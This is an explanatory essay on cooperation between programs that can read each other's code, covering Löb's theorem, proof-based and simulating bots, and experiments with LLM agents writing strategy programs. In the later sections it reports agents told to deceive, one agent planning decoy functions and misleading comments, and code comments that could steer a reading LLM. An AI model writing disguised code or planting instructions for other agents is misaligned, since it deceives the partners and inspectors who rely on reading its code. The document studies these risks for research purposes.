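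Their program, FairBot, cooperates if Peano Arithmetic can prove that the other program cooperates with FairBot, and defects otherwise. As long as Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. The outcome is much less clear when two FairBots meet, because each cooperates only if it can be proved that the other does, so each proof seems to depend on the other.

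The two programs in this puzzle cooperate, but most people who were asked about it predicted otherwise. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put a version of it to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. After a few minutes' discussion, around 95 per cent predicted defection. Most expected an endless chain in which the first program would have to prove that the second proves that the first proves something, and so on.

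The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. In words, if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", the system can also prove the statement itself. In symbols, write ⊢ for "the system proves" and □P for "P has a proof in the system". Then

if ⊢ (□P → P), then ⊢ P.

A consistent system cannot prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if it has a proof. But it can prove this for the statement P, "FairBot cooperates with FairBot", from FairBot's code alone. If P has a proof, FairBot's rule makes it cooperate, so P is true. This gives ⊢ (□P → P), the condition of Löb's theorem, so P has a proof. Both FairBots act on that proof and cooperate.

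The proof of the theorem shows where the endless chain went. Critch and colleagues outline it for programs like these, and with the steps filled in it runs as follows:

1. Construct a sentence Ψ that states "if Ψ has a proof, then the agents cooperate". Arithmetic allows sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can then also prove that Ψ has a proof. Combined with what Ψ states, this yields a proof that the agents cooperate.
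3. The agents' code makes them cooperate if there is such a proof. So if Ψ has a proof, the agents cooperate. This is exactly what Ψ states, so steps 2 and 3 have proved Ψ.
4. Ψ therefore has a proof, and it follows that the agents cooperate.

One sentence that refers to itself does the work of the infinite chain, and the whole argument is finite.

The two FairBots can cooperate without sharing any code. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". Their rules give □A → B and □B → A. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each, so □(A and B) → (A and B), and by Löb's theorem, both A and B are true. Barasz and colleagues show that the programs can also use different programming languages or, within limits, different formal systems.

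### Proofs of limited length

FairBot's choice depends on whether a proof of any length exists, and no real computer can search through all possible proofs. Critch and colleagues therefore limit each program to proofs of up to k characters. DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation") checks every text up to that length and cooperates if one of them proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Otherwise, it defects.

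A version of Löb's theorem for limited proofs still applies. If the system can prove □ₖP(k) → P(k) for all k above some number, where □ₖ means "has a proof of at most k characters", then P(k) has a proof of at most k characters once k is large enough. Two DupocBots with a large budget therefore cooperate. They are also in equilibrium. A firm that replaces its DupocBot could get more than 2 only by defecting against a cooperator, which pays 3, but the remaining DupocBot never cooperates with a defector.

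CupodBot, for "Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection", searches for a proof that the opponent defects and cooperates if it finds none. With a proof-length limit of ten characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. But two CupodBots with large limits defect against each other. A proof that they defect would cause them to defect, so Löb's theorem here leads to mutual defection instead of cooperation. Critch and colleagues conclude that an institution should adopt a rule like DupocBot's before opening its workings to others.

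The result also holds without certainty about the opponent. In a randomised variant, each program looks for a proof that the other cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. Both programs then cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 0.9 when q is 0.95.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when these two programs meet, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they could not prove it. Symmetry suggests this outcome but does not establish it. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" turns one program into the other, which suggests that they make opposite moves, and DupocBot cannot be the one that cooperates while the other defects. But the exchange does not affect the proof checker they use. A statement about cooperation might have a short proof while its mirror image has only a long one, so that one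 search succeeds and the other runs out of budget.

Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by building a proof system that adds two symbols, one for each move, to Peano Arithmetic. An extra axiom states that one symbol equals 0 and the other equals 1, but not which is which. Swapping the symbols throughout a proof therefore always gives another valid proof of exactly the same length.

DupocBot searches for a proof of "CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot", and CupodBot searches for a proof of "DupocBot defects against CupodBot". Each sentence is the mirror image of the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect, and DupocBot would have proved a false statement. The system proves only true statements, so both searches fail. DupocBot then defects by default and CupodBot cooperates by default, so in the data swap they get 3 and 0 respectively. This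 holds for every budget k in the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues chose.

They also wrote the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The formalisation has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. LLM agents wrote most of it, while people designed the definitions and main statements. Nobody has to trust the agents' proofs, because Lean rejects invalid ones. A sceptical reader should still examine the ten definitions on which the theory depends, because Lean does not check whether a definition captures what its author meant.

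Even specialists can misjudge a program of a few lines when they have its complete code. Critch and colleagues had stated that another of their programs, DIMCID, would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. DIMCID defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". In logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its first half is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects also proves this statement, which makes DIMCID defect. Duclaux and colleagues used Löb's theorem to show that, with a large enough budget, DIMCID defects against every opponent.

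### Running the other program

A more direct way to learn what a program will do is to run it. But if two programs each start by running the other, neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) gives a simple solution. With a small probability e, the program cooperates without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's response to it and copies the result.

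If e = 0.1 and two copies meet, the first cooperates at once with probability 0.1. Otherwise it runs the second, which also cooperates at once with probability 0.1 or else runs the first again. Eventually one of these simulated programs takes the 10 per cent branch and cooperates. Each program above it copies that move, up to the real one, so both firms get 2. Each decision takes an average of 1/e = 10 program runs, so an encounter takes about 20 when both sides decide separately.

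Against an unconditional defector, the program cooperates without running a simulation a tenth of the time. Otherwise it simulates the defector, sees that it defects, and defects too. The defector earns 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, well below 2. The simulating program earns 0.9, slightly less than the 1 it would earn by always defecting.

To see whether any other replacement would pay, suppose a firm submits a program that cooperates with probability q when it faces the simulating program. The simulating program then cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)q. The firm's payoff is

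1 − q + 2[e + (1 − e)q] = 1 + 2e + (1 − 2e)q.

If e is below 1/2, the payoff rises with q, so the firm does best by cooperating every time and earning 2. With e = 0.1, the payoff is 1.2 + 0.8q. The calculation assumes that a program cannot tell whether it is in a simulation. A program that could tell would cooperate in every simulation, defect in the real game and earn 3.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The chain of simulations takes the place of the earlier rounds. The table shows what the programs earn in the data swap when DupocBot's budget is large and e is 0.1.

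| Opponent | Copy-checker | DupocBot | Simulating program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Same program, one variable renamed | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Always cooperates | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

The last row matters when cooperators are rare. Suppose a share x of the population runs the simulating program and the rest always defect. The simulating program earns 2x + 0.9(1 − x) on average and a defector earns 1.2x + (1 − x), so the simulating program earns more only if x is more than 1/9. Below that, replicator dynamics eliminates it. If the cooperators run DupocBot instead, they earn 1 + x and the defectors earn 1, so DupocBot spreads from any starting share.

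### Three players and shared randomness

Oesterheld's program doesn't extend easily to larger groups. With three players, each program has two others to simulate, and at e = 0.1 every simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, so the process may never end. If a program instead simulates only one opponent, picked at random, it can fail to identify whom to punish, because an opponent that defects may only be punishing the third player.

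*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this when all programs can read the same list of random numbers. Each program uses the list to determine how many imaginary earlier rounds there have been. It then simulates every program in those rounds with a shortened list, so that all the simulations reach the first round together. Simulating programs can then sustain any payoffs the players can reach, including those that require coordinated random choices, provided each player gets strictly more than their threat point. The programs have to store and reuse results, because recomputing everything makes the expected running time infinite for small e.

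Without a shared list, part of the folk theorem fails. Cooper and colleagues show this with an example in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects while the other two cooperate, the defector gets 14. If the other two each hire a lawyer against the defector, everyone gets 9, but one lawyer alone has no effect.

Now suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, basing the choice on a random number that stays the same throughout any one opponent's simulations. Each of the other two pirates then sees it either always defect or never defect, independently of what the other sees. Both hire lawyers in only 9/16 of cases, and the first pirate averages 10.75. If they punish by defecting instead, the first pirate still averages about 10.66. The first pirate gains by defecting in both cases, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium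 for these programs. Cooper and colleagues also prove that no simulation-based programs can recover the whole folk theorem without shared randomness.

This limit does not apply to the data swap, because each firm's payoff is the sum of two separate effects, a loss of 1 from its own cooperation and a gain of 2 from the other's. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem without shared randomness for all games with this additive structure, again for payoffs strictly above the threat points. The limit applies to games where punishment works only if several players punish together.

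### Programs that nobody can analyse

No general method can determine what every possible program will output, or even whether it will stop. Tennenholtz avoided the problem by allowing only programs without loops. DupocBot defects whenever it finds no proof of cooperation within its budget. This keeps it safe from exploitation, but it also makes it defect against cooperative programs whose code is too complex for it to analyse. Critch and colleagues consider this an advantage because it rewards designers who make cooperation easy to verify.

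The advantage disappears if the agents cannot be made legible. Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. The proof-based approach therefore looks workable for LLM agents only if each agent submits a short strategy program in place of itself. A simulating program can run a network that nobody understands, but it needs a working copy of the opponent, and the simulation never halts if the opponent doesn't. Cooper and colleagues guarantee an answer only against programs that meet certain conditions, such as starting only finitely many simulations of their own.

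### The cost of checking

Checking every text up to a given length takes time that grows exponentially with the length. Critch and colleagues reply that the designer chooses the search order, and that if both programs try the proof of their own mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. This is true, but the shortcut brings back some of the coordination that proofs were meant to replace, because a ready-made proof is less likely to fit the more the two programs differ. In 2022 Critch and colleagues listed a working DupocBot on an ordinary computer as an open problem, and Duclaux and colleagues still prove what the programs do, because running the searches would be impractical.

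Long running times are another standard complaint about simulation, and *A failed solution to open-source game theory* repeats it. A designer can lower e to make the program safer, but decisions then take longer. At e = 0.01, a defector earns only 1.02, but each decision takes 100 runs on average. If each run cost a firm 0.1, even the average of ten runs at e = 0.1 would use up everything it gained from cooperation.

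If checking costs anything, principals who watch their expenses would switch to an unconditional cooperator, which also earns 2 against DupocBot or the simulating program but skips the checking. Once enough principals had switched, defectors could enter and exploit them.

Barasz and colleagues designed a program, PrudentBot, that would stop this drift, though they were not thinking about how much computation programs use. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against an unconditional defector. It therefore exploits unconditional cooperators but cooperates with FairBot and with itself. The second proof often has to show that a search fails, and PrudentBot needs a stronger set of axioms to do this. Duclaux and colleagues built a version with a limited budget. Whether two copies of it cooperate depends on whether a proof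 that a search fails can fit within the same budget as the search, and logicians don't know whether it can.

### Which equilibrium the players reach

When programs can read each other's code, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. If both firms submit programs that always defect, neither gains by changing its program alone, so mutual defection is still a program equilibrium. The folk theorem shows that many unequal deals are equilibria too. The theory so far provides no way to choose among these equilibria, and two firms that write their programs separately may each insist on a different one.

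Duclaux and colleagues applied replicator dynamics, a model of evolutionary selection, to eight programs, with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. The population ended in full cooperation from every random starting mix they tried. DupocBot was the only program present in every fully cooperative equilibrium, always with a probability of at least 1/9. In most runs it survived alongside unconditional cooperators, which gain no advantage in the model from using less computation.

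Adding two programs to the library lowered the share of starting mixes that reached full cooperation to 97.5 per cent. Some match-ups also depend on the unsolved question about proof lengths, and under the opposite assumption the share for the original eight programs was 95.9 per cent. These results are encouraging for a small, hand-picked set of programs, but they provide little evidence about a market in which anyone can write a new program designed to exploit the existing ones.

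Oesterheld told Filan about an early tournament, from around 2014, in which many entries checked whether the opponent's code contained a particular word that signalled cooperation. As Oesterheld remembers it, the winning program contained such words and defected anyway. Programs that check only for words are vulnerable to this trick. It would not have worked against DupocBot, which requires a proof about what the opponent does, but few entrants wrote anything that demanding.

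Filan took part in a later tournament with short JavaScript programs, a time limit and a betting market on the winner. Simple text checks were still common, and Filan thought they were better than nothing for people who could not write a cleverer program. Each person could submit up to three programs. Filan realised only afterwards that the best plan was to submit two that cooperated with the third and defected against everyone else's, then bet on the third to win.

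## LLM agents that write and read strategy programs

Writing a program that analyses another program is hard. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament of the open-source Prisoner's Dilemma, code analysis was so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. A follow-up tournament in 2014 instead gave every program a safe way to simulate its opponent. LLMs make code analysis much easier because they can read and write ordinary programs.

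An LLM agent plays an open-source game by writing its strategy as a short program, usually in Python. The program plays on the agent's behalf and receives the text of the opponent's program as input. If the agents meet again, each can study the code and results from the last match and write a new program.

This setup gives an agent two chances to read its opponent's code. Between matches, the LLM can read the old code and use its full programming ability to analyze it. Program equilibria depend on the other chance, during a match, when the agent's program can read the opponent's current code. The program can do only what the LLM wrote into it, such as search for certain words.

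### Can a model tell what a strategy will do?

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, who ran the first experiments of this kind, began by testing whether models understand strategy code. Their test, SPARC (Strategic Program Analysis for Reciprocal Cooperation), uses 239 repeated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies from a public library. The programs average 76 lines, and 85 of them make random choices. The model reads one program and predicts whether the program will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the programs to get the right answers.

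A name like "TitForTat" reveals how a program behaves, so the test has two harder versions. The masked version replaces strategy names with meaningless labels and removes the comments. The obfuscated version also replaces variable and function names with random strings. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the twelve models.

| Model | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
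| o4-mini (reasoning model) | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, thinking step by step | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, answering at once | 81.7 | 77.2 | 72.2 |
| Mistral Small, thinking step by step | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2 | 47.3 | 41.5 |

The best models evidently follow the logic of the code, since they do nearly as well without helpful names. But a score of 88 per cent is hard to judge because Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner do not report how many of the 239 programs cooperate. If 80 per cent did, a model that always answered "yes" would score 80 per cent. Mistral Small's lowest score on these yes-or-no questions was 40.2 per cent, probably because it gave the same answer to most of them. Always giving the opposite answer would then score about 60 per cent. If that guess is right, o4-mini scores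 far above what a model could get without understanding the programs.

Models did worse on programs that make random choices, though the test may explain part of this. A strategy that defects at random in 5 per cent of rounds will cooperate ten times in a row with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If the researchers ran each program only once, even a model that understood the program perfectly would often give the wrong answer.

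Suppose that in the data swap, an agent cooperates only with programs it judges to be cooperative, and that it judges both cooperators and defectors correctly with probability a. A program that cooperates with this agent gets 2 when judged correctly and 0 otherwise, so it earns 2a on average. A program that defects gets 1 when judged correctly and 3 otherwise, so it earns 3 − 2a on average. Cooperating therefore earns more than defecting if a is above 3/4. At o4-mini's accuracy of 88 per cent, the cooperator earns 1.76 and the defector 1.24, so a reader this accurate could make cooperation worthwhile.

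This calculation assumes that nobody chooses programs to fool the reader, and SPARC's strategies were not written to do so. But a firm that wanted to cheat could write hundreds of defecting programs, test them privately on the same model and submit one that the model misjudges. The reader's accuracy against that program would be close to zero, and the firm would earn 3.

SPARC's question also covers only part of what an agent needs to know. A strategy that cooperates for ten rounds and defects in the eleventh passes the test. So does a strategy that cooperates with unconditional cooperators but exploits an opponent that forgives occasional defections. A strategy can also fail the test and still be a good partner. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but would fail because it exploits unconditional cooperators.

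*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later test with 2026 models. In its main tournament, twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, played newly generated betting games with cards. In a side experiment, LLMs played against fixed programs that other LLMs had written. Disclosing the program's strategy improved the LLM player's result by about 0.7 chips a game, roughly as much as GPT-6 Astra's lead over the average model in the tournament. Models can therefore use what they learn about a strategy, even in games they have never seen. But these games are zero-sum, so anything the LLM gains from the disclosure is lost by the program whose strategy was disclosed. The result is therefore not evidence about cooperation, and the skill needed to recognise a cooperator is also useful for exploiting one.

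### Rewriting code between matches

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents write programs to play against each other. All the agents ran on Kimi K2, an open-weight model. Each of the ten runs had ten matches of ten rounds each. Before every match, each agent saw the results so far and the opponent's program from the previous match. It then wrote a plan in English and turned it into a Python function.

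One of the two games was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the other, the Coin Game, two players move around a small grid and collect coins in two colours. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, that player loses 2 points. Players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

The agents differed only in their instructions. Payoff maximisers had to score as many points as they could. Cooperative agents had the same goal but were also told to cooperate whenever possible, avoid deceiving or harming the opponent, and defend themselves if necessary. Deceptive agents were allowed to mislead the opponent through the logic or presentation of their code.

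GPT-4o judged how each program from the second match onwards related to the opponent's previous one. It found a link in all but 9.9 per cent of cases, so the agents nearly always reacted to what they had read. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences and sometimes copied the opponent's ideas. Deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit weaknesses and were the only ones to write misleading code more than occasionally. Payoff maximisers mixed attack and defence.

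The judge, GPT-4o, read each agent's English plan as well as its code, while the opponents saw only the code. Because a deceptive agent's plan may describe the deception openly, the verdicts measure how often agents tried to mislead, but not whether someone who saw only the code would have noticed.

Deceptive agents did not score much more than their opponents in either game. All three types of agent generally scored best against cooperative agents, which lost some points to exploitation, but not many.

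Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also measured how much the programs themselves read each other, by tracing whether the opponent's code affected any decision in each program. Such reading was most common in the first match, when the agents had no earlier program to study, and then dropped sharply. From then on, the agents did most of their reading between matches and wrote programs that responded to the opponent's moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler as the agents settled on variants of tit for tat. In the Coin Game, they grew more complicated until the last match, when they became slightly simpler.

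This weakens the experiment as evidence for program equilibrium. Tit for tat can sustain cooperation in a ten-round match without access to anyone's code, because a player who defects can expect retaliation in the next round. To find out what the visible code added, researchers would have to run the same agents with their programs hidden, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner report no such comparison. Because agents read each other's programs only between matches, an agent may also be responding to a program its opponent has already replaced.

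In each of ten runs of a smaller experiment, two DeepSeek-V3 agents separately wrote programs that were supposed to read each other during the match and cooperate with code similar to their own. Over 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. A program that cooperates only with an exact copy would have defected throughout unless the agents had written identical text.

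The result is encouraging, but the similarity checks may not explain it. The instructions recommended tit for tat as a fallback, and tit for tat also keeps cooperating after mutual cooperation. The instructions also suggested crude checks, such as counting how often the words for cooperation and defection appear in the opponent's code. A defector could pass such a check by repeating the word for cooperation throughout its program, but no opponent in this experiment tried this.

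### A program written to mislead

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner print one deceptive agent's plan and the resulting program. The agent was playing its ninth match of the Coin Game against a payoff maximiser. It had worked out that the opponent's program followed a simple greedy rule, so it planned to predict the opponent's next move before choosing its own.

The plan also included ways to hide this. The program should contain a decoy function that looked like a greedy rule but never made the real decision. The program should also reuse the opponent's helper functions so that the code looked "harmless and familiar", and its comments should describe it as a slightly improved greedy strategy.

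The finished program has no decoy and no comments. It reuses the opponent's functions, but anyone who reads Python can see the loop that tries each move and predicts the reply. Most of the deception in the model's plan is missing from the code. This is only one program by a 2025 model, and a more careful programmer would have written what the plan described.

The program also has mistakes that were probably unintentional. Judging by the variable names, it passes the two coins to the opponent's rule in the wrong order, so it predicts that the opponent will prefer the wrong colour. It also counts taking the opponent's coin as a 2-point swing, but the correct figure is 3, because the taker gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. According to the plan, the program would predict the opponent's next step perfectly, so an inspector who relied on the plan would have been wrong about both the decoy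 and the prediction.

### Which agents would spread

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran replicator dynamics on the average payoffs of all three types to see which would spread. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers took over from every starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable, so which type took over depended on the starting mix.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the cooperative agents survived in the Prisoner's Dilemma because tit for tat is effective and easy to write, whereas good play in the Coin Game is harder to express in a program. This seems plausible. Models have also been trained on decades of writing about the Prisoner's Dilemma. A real negotiation between two companies' agents is more likely to resemble the less familiar Coin Game. The agents in the stable deceptive population do not necessarily all defect, since the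 instructions suggested deception only where it would benefit them.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the outcomes as approximate program equilibria, but they compared only three types of agent, all based on a single model given different instructions. A population that resists these three types may still be vulnerable to a program that none of them wrote.

### Programmatic Iterated Best Response

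The agents in these matches could revise their code in any way they liked. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, turned revision into an algorithm called Programmatic Iterated Best Response. Its inputs are a game, two agents, the number of turns K and the number of attempts per turn T. Each agent begins with a starting program, and the algorithm proceeds as follows:

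1. One agent's program stays fixed. The other agent's LLM reads it and writes a program intended to earn as much as possible against it.
2. A test run checks that the new program works. If it crashes, the LLM receives the error message.
3. The two programs play several times, and the LLM receives the full record of moves and payoffs.
4. A tool called TextGrad turns this feedback into written criticism and uses it to improve the LLM's instructions. The LLM then tries again, until it has made T attempts.
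5. The algorithm records the current pair of programs and the sum of their payoffs. The agents swap roles and return to step 1, for K turns in all.
6. The output is the recorded pair with the highest total payoff.

Lin and colleagues ran the algorithm with o4-mini on three small games in which both players always receive the same payoff. In one game, each player gets 11 if both choose the first action, but loses 30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. The agents found the best outcome in all three games almost immediately.

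They had more trouble on a five-by-five grid where two agents had to stand next to a piece of food and pick it up together. Scores in individual games came close to the best known score of about 0.554, but the average varied widely and fell in the later steps. Some programs crashed and produced no score. The algorithm returned the highest-scoring pair, from step 16, so the returned pair's score does not reflect how unstable the process was. Lin and colleagues say they are still working on the algorithm's robustness.

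No player in these games gains by defecting, so the experiments do not test cooperation in a social dilemma. The LLM reads the opponent's code when it writes a program, but the finished program does not read that code when it runs. This could cause problems in the data swap. Suppose both agents start with programs that always cooperate. The first agent's best response is to defect, which gives it 3 and the second agent 0. The second agent's best response is then to defect too, which lowers the total payoff from 3 to 2, and further turns change nothing. The algorithm would then return the recorded pair with the highest total, in which the first agent exploits the second.

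To avoid this, the agents would have to write programs that examine the opponent during play, as DupocBot does. They would also need a way to choose among the resulting equilibria, because a self-interested principal has no reason to accept the pair with the highest total payoff if its own share is small. Lin and colleagues justify fully exchanging code only for games in which the players share a goal and for zero-sum games in which a system plays itself.

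### Inspecting strategies before deployment

Code can be useful even if the agents never show it to each other, because developers can read and test a strategy before releasing it. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. Each model wrote 25 strategies per attitude in each of three prompting styles, 450 in total. GPT-4o translated the English descriptions of the strategies into Python. The researchers then checked the programs by hand, repaired bugs where the intention was clear and replaced the other faulty strategies.

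They also simulated selection in populations of twelve. After every player has played every other, the simulation copies one player, chosen with probability proportional to its payoff, and the copy replaces a player picked at random. This repeats until only one attitude is left. The three attitudes start in equal numbers, so each would win a third of the time by chance. In 100 runs per prompting style, the aggressive attitude won 13 to 19 per cent of the time with GPT-4o's strategies. With Claude's strategies and the basic prompt, it won 4 per cent of the time.

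Aggressive strategies did better when moves were noisy and when the model was asked to criticise and rewrite its own strategy. When each move had a 10 per cent chance of flipping, they usually won more often, perhaps because an occasional deliberate defection could be mistaken for an accident. With GPT-4o, rewriting raised their payoff against cooperative strategies from 2.09 to 2.57 points a round, while cooperative strategies still earned about 3 from each other. In 2025 the models were better at writing cooperative strategies than aggressive ones, but that advantage may shrink as the models improve.

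Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale with newer models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 9,216 strategies for three group games, half with instructions to be selfish and half to serve the group. In the public goods game, contributions double. In the collective risk game, everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes. In the third game, the players harvest a resource that regrows. Each program receives as input only the number of other players who cooperated in the previous round.

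One of Claude's selfish programs for the public goods game shows what a reader can learn in advance. In simplified form, its rule is:

```
def choose(round, last_round, others_cooperating, group_size):
    if round <= 2 or round == last_round:
        return DEFECT
    if others_cooperating >= 2:
        p = (others_cooperating - 1) / group_size
        return COOPERATE with probability p, otherwise DEFECT
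    return DEFECT
```

In a group of four whose other members always contribute, p is (3 − 1)/4, or one half. The program never contributes in the first two rounds or the last round, so in a 20-round game it contributes 8.5 times on average, while the others contribute 20 times each. An inspector can work this out in a minute. With an LLM that chose each move afresh, the inspector would need many trial games to get the same information, and the next trial might turn out differently.

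Short programs also take little compute to test exhaustively. Willis and colleagues ran every strategy 30 times against each of the 5,461 possible histories of opponents' behaviour in a four-player game of up to seven rounds. Gemini's programs were much less cooperative than the others when the instructions favoured the group. In the public goods game, they cooperated in 39 per cent of situations, compared with 68 per cent for Claude's and 67 per cent for GPT's. The tests also showed that one prompt did not work as intended. When told to be "collective" in the harvesting game, all three models wrote strategies closer to the selfish ones than to those written under synonyms such as "altruistic".

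Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude and tended to copy users with higher payoffs. The table gives averages over 100 simulations, each of 2,000 generations. The total payoff is on a scale from 0 (the worst possible) to 100 (the best possible).

| Game | Total payoff, groups of 4 | Total payoff, groups of 64 | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 |
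|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65 | 4 | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57 | 23 | 18% | 9% |
| Harvesting | 91 | 15 | 56% | 19% |

In small groups, cooperators sometimes end up together by chance and do very well, which gives others a reason to copy them. In groups of 64 this almost never happens, and selfish strategies take over. Varying the strength of selection changed the figures but not the general result that large groups fare worse.

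Inspection did not prevent this collapse, because nobody in the simulation could reject a program. An inspector might not have rejected the selfish programs anyway, because each did what its user asked and the harm came from their combination. Readable strategies help only if somebody sets a standard for the whole group and can exclude programs that fall short, or if the programs can read each other and respond.

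### How far readable code can be trusted

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call it an open question whether LLM-written code can meet "machine-checkable safety proofs". Neither they, Lin and colleagues, nor Willis and colleagues attempted such proofs. The machine-checked theorems of Duclaux and colleagues cover only programs in a small language built for the purpose, not Python that an LLM writes freely.

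Without a proof, an inspector has to rely on testing the program and reading its code. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a player can change what its program does on any input outside the test set without affecting the test results. Willis and colleagues' exhaustive test has this gap too. Its 5,461 histories cover only games with four players and seven rounds, and a program can check the group size and game length before choosing how to act. Someone reading the code could spot such a check, which is a good reason to combine testing with reading.

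*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which LLMs write programs for games with hidden information, such as an opponent's cards. Some of those programs read the hidden cards directly from the computer's memory, so the system scans parts of the code to make sure that they use only information the player is allowed to see. It is much harder to scan a program for whether it will treat a business partner fairly, because that question is broader and less well defined than whether the program reads forbidden data.

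When the reader is another LLM, a program's text can also influence how that LLM behaves. In one of Lin and colleagues' runs, both finished programs contained comments telling the other agent that the program was cooperating and asking it to do the same. These comments were true, but a dishonest program could include the same comment, or an instruction that the reading model mistakes for part of its own task. Removing comments before anyone reads the code, as SPARC's masked version does, prevents the most obvious form of this manipulation. Misleading function names and decoy code would remain, though o4-mini's SPARC scores give some hope that good models can understand code without relying on names.

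o4-mini is a model from 2025, and its successors are much better programmers, so they would probably score higher on SPARC. They would probably also write better disguises. None of these experiments set a strong deceiver against a strong reader who had only the code to go on, and that contest would say more about the safety of open-source agents than another point or two on SPARC.

All of this assumes that the program itself determines the agent's moves. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner enforced this by allowing only a few simple tools, such as random numbers and text search. A commercial agent is likely to need more. If its code sends the situation to a language model and returns the model's answer, the code is short and readable but no longer describes the agent's behaviour. To predict the next move, the other side would have to know the model, its instructions and everything in its context, and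 the company that runs the model could change it at any time.

A principal can avoid this by having the LLM write the strategy and then keeping the LLM out of the decisions until the match is over. This reduces flexibility, because a fixed program cannot deal with an offer that its author did not foresee. The loss is small in a data swap, but a short program may be unable to handle an open-ended negotiation.

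## Cooperation when agents see only a description, a test result or a similarity score

Few companies would give a business partner the neural network behind their negotiating agent, along with its instructions and their customers' data. The partner usually sees only limited information, such as a written description of the agent's behavior, some test results, or a score for how similar the two agents are. Any of these can support cooperation in theory, but in practice much depends on whether the information would be different if the agent were a cheat.

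### Strategies written in plain English

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Michael Glass writes each strategy as a short English document instead of code. One player, the dictator, alone decides whether to split 60 units equally with the other player, the recipient, or take them all. A language model makes this decision by reading both players' documents and applying the dictator's rule to the recipient. Glass tested nine strategies, pairing each with itself and every other strategy in both roles, and Claude Opus 4.6 made all 81 decisions.

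Glass values v units at ln(1 + v), so each further unit is worth less than the one before. A dictator who takes everything gets ln 61, or 4.11, and one who shares gets ln 31, or 3.43. Sharing lowers the dictator's payoff by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43. The ratio, about 5.07, is the game's exchange rate, meaning that receiving one share makes up for giving about five. In the data swap, where the cooperator loses 1 and the other side gains 2, the rate is 2.

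| Strategy | Rule for the dictator | Shares given | Shares received | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the recipient would share with me | 8 | 8 | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Take from selfish strategies and from any that share with them | 3 | 7 | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Treat recipients as they would treat someone who always shares | 5 | 7 | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator | Share with strategies that reciprocate | 7 | 7 | 56.3 |
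| Anti-exploiter | Share if the recipient's document looks kind or cooperative | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
| Universalizability | Share if copies of the recipient would share with each other | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
| Intelligence | Share if the recipient's choice depends on its opponent in a non-trivial way | 7 | 6 | 52.9 |
| Generous | Always share | 9 | 5 | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always take | 0 | 1 | 40.4 |

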